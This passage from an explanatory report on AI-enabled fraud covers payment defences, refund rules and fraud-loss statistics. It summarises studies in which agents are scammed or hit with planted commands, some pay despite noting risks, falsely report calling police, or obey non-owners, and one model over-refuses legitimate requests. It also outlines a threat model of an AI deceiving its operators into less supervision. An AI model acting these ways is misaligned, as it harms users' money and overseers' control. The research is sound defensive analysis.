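Companies often handle account recovery through a help desk. An attacker can call it, pose as an employee with a new phone and ask for access. The employee's passkey is then irrelevant, because the attacker is putting pressure on the help-desk worker instead. A firm can require help-desk staff to call the employee back on a number already on file, or to involve the employee's manager, but this slows down everyone who really has lost a phone.

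Some services also let people sign in on one device, such as a television without a keyboard, by approving the login from another. An attacker can start such a login and persuade the target to approve it on the genuine website, which then gives the attacker's device access. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the target is using it on the genuine website. The Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic investigated abused this kind of sign-in. Companies that don't need it can switch it off.

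### A second channel the attacker does not control

Out-of-band verification means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. Marta needs to call a number she had before Daniel first wrote to her, not the one in his email signature, and it has to reach somebody who would know whether the merchant had changed banks. A patient attacker could get her to update the merchant's phone number one week and ask for the money the next, so a change of contact details needs the same check as a change of bank details.

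Many companies seem to skip this check. Singapore's police reported that losses to business email compromise, the category that includes the fraud on Marta, rose from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. Cases rose from 156 to 262, and the average loss rose from about S$125,000 to S$219,000, although a few very large thefts could account for much of the increase in the average. Some victims found out only when the real supplier sent a late payment notice.

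Banks can also give customers a second channel for verifying incoming calls. Singapore's major retail banks now send a notice through their apps when they ring a customer. A fraudster with a perfect voice clone can't produce that notice, but the customer has to remember to look for it.

Companies can also require two people to approve a payment. If an attacker fools one employee in ten and the second person checks separately, the attacker should fool both about once in a hundred attempts. If Marta forwards Daniel's email to her boss and he approves the payment based on that email, the chance of fooling both stays close to one in ten. An agent can also befriend both of them at little extra cost. Small firms often have no second person to approve payments, and Marta's attacker chose her firm because she paid the invoices alone.

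### Checking and slowing payments

If Marta skips the phone call, her bank may still stop the payment. British banks use a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Marta would type the merchant's name and see a warning that the account belonged to somebody else. Daniel would need a good excuse for the mismatch, or a money mule whose company had a similar name. The check does not protect a victim who already expects to pay a stranger, because the stranger's name will match.

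A bank must also have verified the name. Singapore's banks scrapped customer nicknames on the payment service PayNow in June 2026 because scammers used them to pose as other people and organisations.

Besides names, it is worth checking whether the account number belongs to the bank shown on a payment instruction. Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026) describes customers of an Australian bank who lost A$475,000 after bringing it a scammer's payment instruction. The document carried one bank's logo, but the account number belonged to another bank. The financial complaints authority ordered the customers' bank to refund them because it should have questioned the mismatch.

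Banks can also hold an unusual transfer while a specialist phones the customer. That gives the victim time to think and a second person to talk to, but a victim who has trusted a persona for months may defend it to the bank. Scammers can also split a large payment into several small ones. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found some evidence of this.

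Scammers need money mules however many AI agents they run, and banks that receive stolen money can look for these mules. In a Singapore trial, police gave banks the numbers of accounts linked to scams. For each one, the banks found at least one more account that nobody had reported. Even so, victims' payment firms in Britain have recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to reimburse.

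### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's payment firm and the one that received the money each pay half. The rule also covers very small businesses, so Marta's employer would probably get back its £18,400, perhaps minus an excess of up to £100.

Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with 2023.

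| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Value of scams over Faster Payments, the main instant transfer system | Down about 21%, or £73 million a year |
| Share of losses refunded | Up from 54% to 65% |
| Added costs for payment firms, apart from refunds | £44 million to £56 million a year |
| Scam payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover | Up £39 million between 2023 and 2025 |

The Payment Systems Regulator reports a higher refund rate because it leaves out claims that firms judged to be outside the rule. It says victims got back 88% of their losses on the remaining claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR, 2026).

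The rule probably caused part of the fall in scams. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. Several firms told the evaluators that having to pay refunds had made them invest. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

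The results provide little evidence about romance-baiting. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, but investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams. Cheap agents should make such scams more profitable, although the data don't show that agents were responsible for the rise.

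Some critics object to the rule's cost. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, but the calculation leaves out scams that moved elsewhere. If all of the £39 million rise in payments abroad came from scammers avoiding the rule, the real reduction would be £34 million, less than the rule costs. Some of that rise would surely have happened anyway, and domestic scams might have grown without the rule, so the true net benefit could be positive or negative.

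Others worry that people who expect a refund will take less care or make false claims (moral hazard). Firms have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and Frontier Economics found no sign that customers had become more careless. But only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. A few firms already suspect more false claims than they can prove.

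### Singapore's restriction orders and Australia's wider duties

Refunds do not stop victims from sending more money, but Singapore's police can, by ordering banks to restrict the account of anyone they think is about to pay a scammer. They consider, for example, whether the person has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer (The Star, *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025). An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times (The Standard, *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*). The person can still withdraw money for living expenses.

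The police rarely use this power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), compared with nearly 17,000 scam cases in the first half of that year. The orders therefore can't explain much of Singapore's recent fall in losses. Ten of the 12 people under orders had to apply to the police for money for daily expenses. A member of parliament asked about milder limits, such as a cap on transfers, but the minister replied that banks would need to make major changes to their systems. Two of the orders ran to the legal maximum of about six months, and an AI agent could wait for them to expire at very little cost.

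Both approaches act on the payment, but most scams start elsewhere. In Singapore, scammers first approached 89% of victims through online platforms. The PSR says that technology and telecoms firms must also act. Australia is going further by giving banks, telecoms providers and digital platforms legal duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so there are no results yet. Penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026).

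The draft codes in the Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—SPF Codes) Instrument 2026* (2026) include name checks, limits on high-risk payments and blocks on accounts linked to scams. The government has also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000. Mallesons reports a median loss of A$400 in 2025, so the refunds could cover well over half of reported scams, though a much smaller share of the money lost. Refunds without a full investigation might also attract false claims, which AI agents could file in bulk.

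The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) objects that the banks' duties would entrench "debanking", in which banks turn away customers they consider risky. The council represents digital-asset businesses, which have an interest in the outcome, but some people Frontier Economics interviewed in Britain raised a similar concern.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

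Platforms could make scammers' accounts much scarcer by allowing each person only one, so that an operator who wanted 500 accounts on one platform would need 500 people. A proof-of-person credential is a digital token designed for this. An issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is real and doesn't already have a credential. The person's device then stores the credential and can prove to a website that it holds a valid one without revealing whose it is. The device gives each website a different code, so a website can recognise a banned user who comes back, but two websites can't use their codes to find out which users they share.

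Singapore already has a crude version of this, without the anonymity. Since February 2026, one person can hold at most ten postpaid SIM cards, so holding 500 requires at least 50 people.

Privacy depends heavily on the issuer, which has to keep some record of who has a credential, and perhaps a scan of their face or eyes, to avoid issuing a second one to the same person. Careful cryptography can keep the issuer from learning where people use their credentials. However, a government that issues credentials could still refuse one to a critic, and people without documents could be shut out of ordinary websites.

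The credentials are also easy to rent out. Criminals already pay people to lend their bank accounts, and a compound could confiscate the credentials of its trafficked workers. Still, if renting a credential cost $50 and the platform banned it after 20 conversations, renting would add $2.50 to the cost of each conversation, many times the price of the model. Requiring a face scan at every login would make renting harder, but would give up some of the privacy that makes the scheme acceptable.

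Like a successful video call, even a credential that nobody has rented can't show who writes the messages or whether the person is honest.

### AI assistants as guards and as targets

A target can also use AI to check what a stranger sends. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, rebuilt 363 reported scam websites as working copies and added 53 legitimate ones. When they asked agents running on six models whether a site was a scam, the agents recognised 97% of the scam sites. They wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites, depending on the model.

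This is impressive, but the researchers made sure each fake showed a visible warning sign, and they had to add one themselves on about half of the sites. Even a low rate of false alarms is a nuisance when scams are uncommon. If one site in a hundred were fake and an assistant wrongly flagged 4% of the others, about four in five of its warnings would be about honest sites. Friendly messages are probably harder to judge than websites, since the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed romance-baiting altogether.

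The agents did much worse when Wu and colleagues asked them to buy, book or download something from the same sites. The fraud succeeded in 11% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% against Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% against Kimi K3 and 35% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Like passkeys, the agents protected logins better than money. They went ahead with 28% of fraudulent payments but complied with only 2% of requests for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

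In 45% of the successful frauds, the agent had noted a specific risk before going ahead. One agent paid a fee of 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100. Agents that had voiced a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason for continuing, but a request to book a flat does not authorise an unexplained deposit to a stranger.

Adding one sentence to the request, saying that some websites may be scams, cut the scams' success rate by 24 percentage points across the three models tested, to only a few per cent. Completed purchases on honest sites also fell by three points. Telling agents that the money was real made almost no difference. Two models were allowed to make out-of-band checks by consulting other websites, but never did so in 100 attempts. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether a person would be safer shopping alone.

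An attacker can also talk to the assistant directly. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated bank accounts, contacts and messaging apps, and had GPT-5.4 pose as relatives, colleagues or officials who needed money or information. Success rates for attacks in Chinese ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against a small Qwen model. Rates in English ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, but the researchers did not test GPT-6 in English.

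The agents could have rung a family member to check the story, but no model checked even a third of the claims it could have checked. Some falsely reported that they had called the police. The attacks worked much better in the harder scenarios, where nobody was available to confirm the story and the attacker knew far more about the user. He and colleagues conclude that access to a second channel is the main defence, but the attacker's extra knowledge may explain much of the increase, especially as the agents so rarely checked anything. In the hardest scenarios, an accomplice answered the call and confirmed the lie, and agents that had checked were then more confident about paying.

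Safety instructions greatly helped some models, but not against every kind of attack. The table shows the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese.

| | Deception alone | Deception plus planted commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Added safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.4 was also less useful than its low failure rates suggest, because it refused 45% of legitimate requests, and 55% with the safety instructions. He and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on simulated attacks, which cut its failure rate from 84.3% to 38.8% while it refused only 5% of legitimate requests. That is a better balance, but few people would give an assistant with that failure rate access to their bank account.

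Live agents have similar weaknesses. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had real email accounts. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and one disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. The team ignored the software's security advice and looked for failures rather than measuring how often they occur.

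Owners can limit the damage with controls outside the model. If a bank caps what the assistant can spend and asks the owner to approve every new payee, an attacker who fools the assistant still needs the owner's approval. As with two-person approval, this works only if the owner checks the payment without relying on the assistant's account of it.

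## Forecasts of scale and recorded losses

How much to spend on these controls depends on how much fraud AI agents will add. Official forecasts have mostly been right about the direction of change, but they gave few numbers. Published loss figures can't show how much of the recent growth in losses is due to AI.

### Forecasts and how they have fared

In January 2024, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast to 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, extended the forecast by two years.

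| Forecast | By when | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help attackers mainly with social engineering, and help unskilled ones most | 2025 | Broadly right, since trafficked workers with no training in languages now write fluently in several |
| Everyone will find it hard to tell whether an email is genuine | 2025 | Right about the wording, though most people still don't click |
| Skilled criminals will sell AI tools to others | 2025 and after | Right, as with the Telegram bot for romance scams |
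| AI will increase familiar kinds of attack, not create new ones | 2027 | Right so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | 2027 | Still open |

The last forecast matters most for end-to-end automation. The NCSC expected skilled people to stay involved in advanced intrusions into computer systems, and a person still revised the agents' instructions in the espionage group's phishing operation. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's incident came closer to a counterexample, but its deception failed and no attacker had set it up. The forecast doesn't cover fraud that takes less skill, such as a scam over a delivery fee, so it could hold through 2027 even if unattended fraud became common.

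In 2024 the NCSC also wrote that more frequent, complex and damaging attacks would be a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

Warnings in autumn 2026 fit the forecast of more attacks of familiar kinds. According to CyberScoop, the NCSC reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, which it described as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning about AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. Both warnings concern cyberattacks in general, including break-ins through software flaws, so neither shows how many people AI agents are deceiving.

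Forecasts of financial losses are harder to check. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a projection that scams in which victims make the payment themselves will cost $7.6 billion by 2028 across six large markets for instant payments, growing 12% a year. Fraud losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) grew about twice as fast, from $12.8 billion in 2024 to about $16 billion in 2025. The FTC figures cover different countries and payments, so they don't refute the projection, and neither growth rate shows how much AI contributed.

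### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. These complaints were 2.2% of all those made to the FBI's internet crime centre, and their losses were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported. That total also includes losses from crimes such as data breaches.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
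|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Each complaint has only one type, so a victim of romance-baiting may appear under investment fraud. The romance figures also include calls in which someone poses as a relative in distress, sometimes using a cloned voice. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls.

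The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the count can include scams in which AI did none of the deceiving. For example, someone who lost money on a fake AI trading program might mention AI even if a person ran the whole scam.

The count probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes, because victims can report only what they noticed. All the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, so many victims must have unknowingly received AI-polished messages. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved.

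The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from the type of fraud. Investment fraud losses are high whether or not the victim mentions AI, averaging about $145,000 in complaints that mention it and $118,500 across all investment complaints.

### Estimating unreported losses

Most victims never complain to an official body, so true losses are much higher than reported ones. The FTC (2025) estimated that Americans lost between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, compared with the $12.8 billion they reported. Both ends of this range are based on a study that matched customer records from nine of the agency's court cases to the complaints it had received. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% had complained in cases where it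 was higher.

To estimate the true losses, the FTC divided the reported losses by the share that it assumed people report.

| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion | About $176 billion |

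Almost all of the difference between the low and high estimates comes from the last row. The low estimate assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it, and the high one assumes that only 6.7% do. None of the nine court cases had an average loss that large, so the FTC had no direct evidence for the group that accounts for over 90% of reported losses. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, since some victims of large frauds are too ashamed to report them, but the high one could be wrong by a wide margin.

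The FTC has since estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, of which they reported about $3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Fortune mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year for all scams, over twice the FTC's high figure for 2024.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies every loss reported to the FBI by 7.1, which gives an estimate of $148.2 billion for 2025. This falls within the FTC's range for 2024, but a single multiplier hides the uncertainty about large losses.

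The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That figure matches the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1. But the FBI applies its AI label to complaints already counted in its total, so the $148.2 billion already includes the $6.3 billion. The calculation also assumes that people report AI-related fraud as often as other crimes, which nobody has established.

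### Why the totals can't isolate AI's effect

Reported losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and their percentage growth has been slower since.

| Year | All losses reported to the FBI | Change | Losses reported to the FTC by people 60 and over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | $0.6 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | $1.0 billion | +67% |
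| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | $1.6 billion | +60% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $1.9 billion | +19% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $2.4 billion | +26% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $3.0 billion | +25% |

AI may still have had an effect. In dollars, the losses reported to the FBI increased most in 2024 and 2025, and growth might have slowed further without AI. But anyone who attributes the recent rise to AI also has to explain the earlier one.

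A small number of people lost very large sums. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people who reported losing money to fraud rose by 59%, while the amount they lost rose by 300%. By 2024, losses above $100,000 made up 5% of these reports and 68% of the money. Cheap AI agents should instead produce many more small losses, because they make it profitable to target poorer victims. The losses recorded so far look more like the work of scam compounds with staff skilled at getting victims to pay, though those staff may be using AI to write.

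Cloned voices should help impersonation more than any other kind of fraud. The FTC (2026) reports that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Total losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold over the same period, although the two agencies count different things.

Changes in reporting also affect the totals. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that a simpler complaints website substantially increased reports. Changes in how victims pay may also affect the totals, since more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Police crackdowns and refund rules can move scams from one country or payment method to another.

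Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure AI's effect, because some of those scams would have worked without it. Researchers would need to compare similar victims or operations with and without AI. They could track losses in countries whose languages few scammers could write before machine translation improved, or compare AI agents with human workers in the records of one seized operation.

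### Could automated deception be catastrophic?

Some warnings about AI and deception go well beyond lost savings, to large-scale deaths or damage that a country could not soon repair. They combine four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

#### Much more ordinary fraud

Fraud alone would become catastrophic only if agents reached far more people, enough of those people paid, criminals managed to move the money, and losses grew until they threatened banks or the wider economy. The evidence that agents could reach far more people is good, since a conversation now costs cents. The experiments on persuasion and trust give some support to the idea that enough people would pay, though none involved large sums.

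The later steps of the argument are much weaker. Even the FTC's high estimate of losses for 2024 is well under 1% of US GDP, so losses would need to rise many times over to threaten the economy. Such a rise is unlikely because accounts and money mules are scarce and scammers compete for the same victims.

The national average is a poor reason for complacency because it does not show how severe some individual losses are. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 and over told the FBI that they had each lost more than $100,000, and many of them have little time to earn it back.

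#### Loss of trust in remote communication

If fakes become common, people may stop believing genuine calls and messages. That would be dangerous if they had no reliable way to check what was real and ignored something vital, such as an evacuation order.

There are early signs of the first step. Players of Müller and Choong's listening game now mistake real voices for fakes more often than players did in 2021. FTC staff also phone older people who seem to be in the middle of a scam by someone posing as the agency. The staff report that it can be hard to convince these people that the call is genuine, which makes the scam harder to stop.

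The rest of the argument is doubtful mainly because people can learn to trust a channel instead of a voice. Singapore's banks already confirm their calls through an app, and people still use email after decades of spam. Such replacements cost money and will probably reach some people late, so a long period of inconvenience and missed warnings seems more likely than a collapse.

#### Manipulating people who control critical systems

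An attacker might instead target the few people who can shut down part of a power grid, release dangerous material or approve a very large payment. The attacker would have to find them, win their trust and get them to do something harmful. Colleagues and safety systems would also have to fail to stop the action in time, and its effects would have to spread.

Attackers can already carry out the early steps. For example, the espionage group's automated phishing gave it access to official email. The FBI warned in May and December 2025 about people impersonating senior US officials in malicious messages.

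Agents would also let an attacker approach many such people at once. If 200 employees could each cause the same harm and each had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in would be 87%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one employee's report could alert the other 199.

Cost has never protected these targets very well, because a government that wants to deceive a grid engineer can afford to have a trained officer spend a year on it. This weakens the case that AI changes the targets' situation. Agents make more difference to small groups without such officers, but those groups would still need to know which action would cause lasting damage.

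Little evidence supports the later steps. Tricking someone into revealing a password or making a payment is very different from getting them to override a safety system. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to keep pace, but it was writing about attackers who use AI to find software flaws, which may not require deceiving anyone.

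#### AI systems that manipulate people for their own ends

The last claim doesn't involve a criminal. For it to come true, an AI system would have to pursue something its operators didn't want, conclude that deceiving people would help, and get the chance to do so without being stopped. It would then have to persuade people to give it something important, such as more access or less supervision, and keep that advantage after they became suspicious.

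Models have much of the necessary ability. They have out-argued champion debaters, and one won volunteers' trust over a week while denying that it was an AI. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute adds evidence that an agent may deceive outsiders without being told to. But that agent used deception to pursue a task people had given it, so the incident is not evidence that it had a lasting goal of its own. Ordinary human caution was also enough to stop the agent.

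An AI system could cause harm just by pursuing an assigned task through unauthorised means, without having a deep or permanent goal. It could also mislead the staff of the company that built it without using a false identity, because they already talk to the company's models every day and rely on their advice. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that quiet hints from a familiar assistant do little but open argument works much better, and an assistant has many legitimate occasions to argue for a decision.

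This claim has the least direct evidence for its full chain of steps, and past losses are also least useful for assessing it. Fraud statistics record what criminals have taken from victims, so they would not include an AI system that persuaded its own operators to supervise it less.
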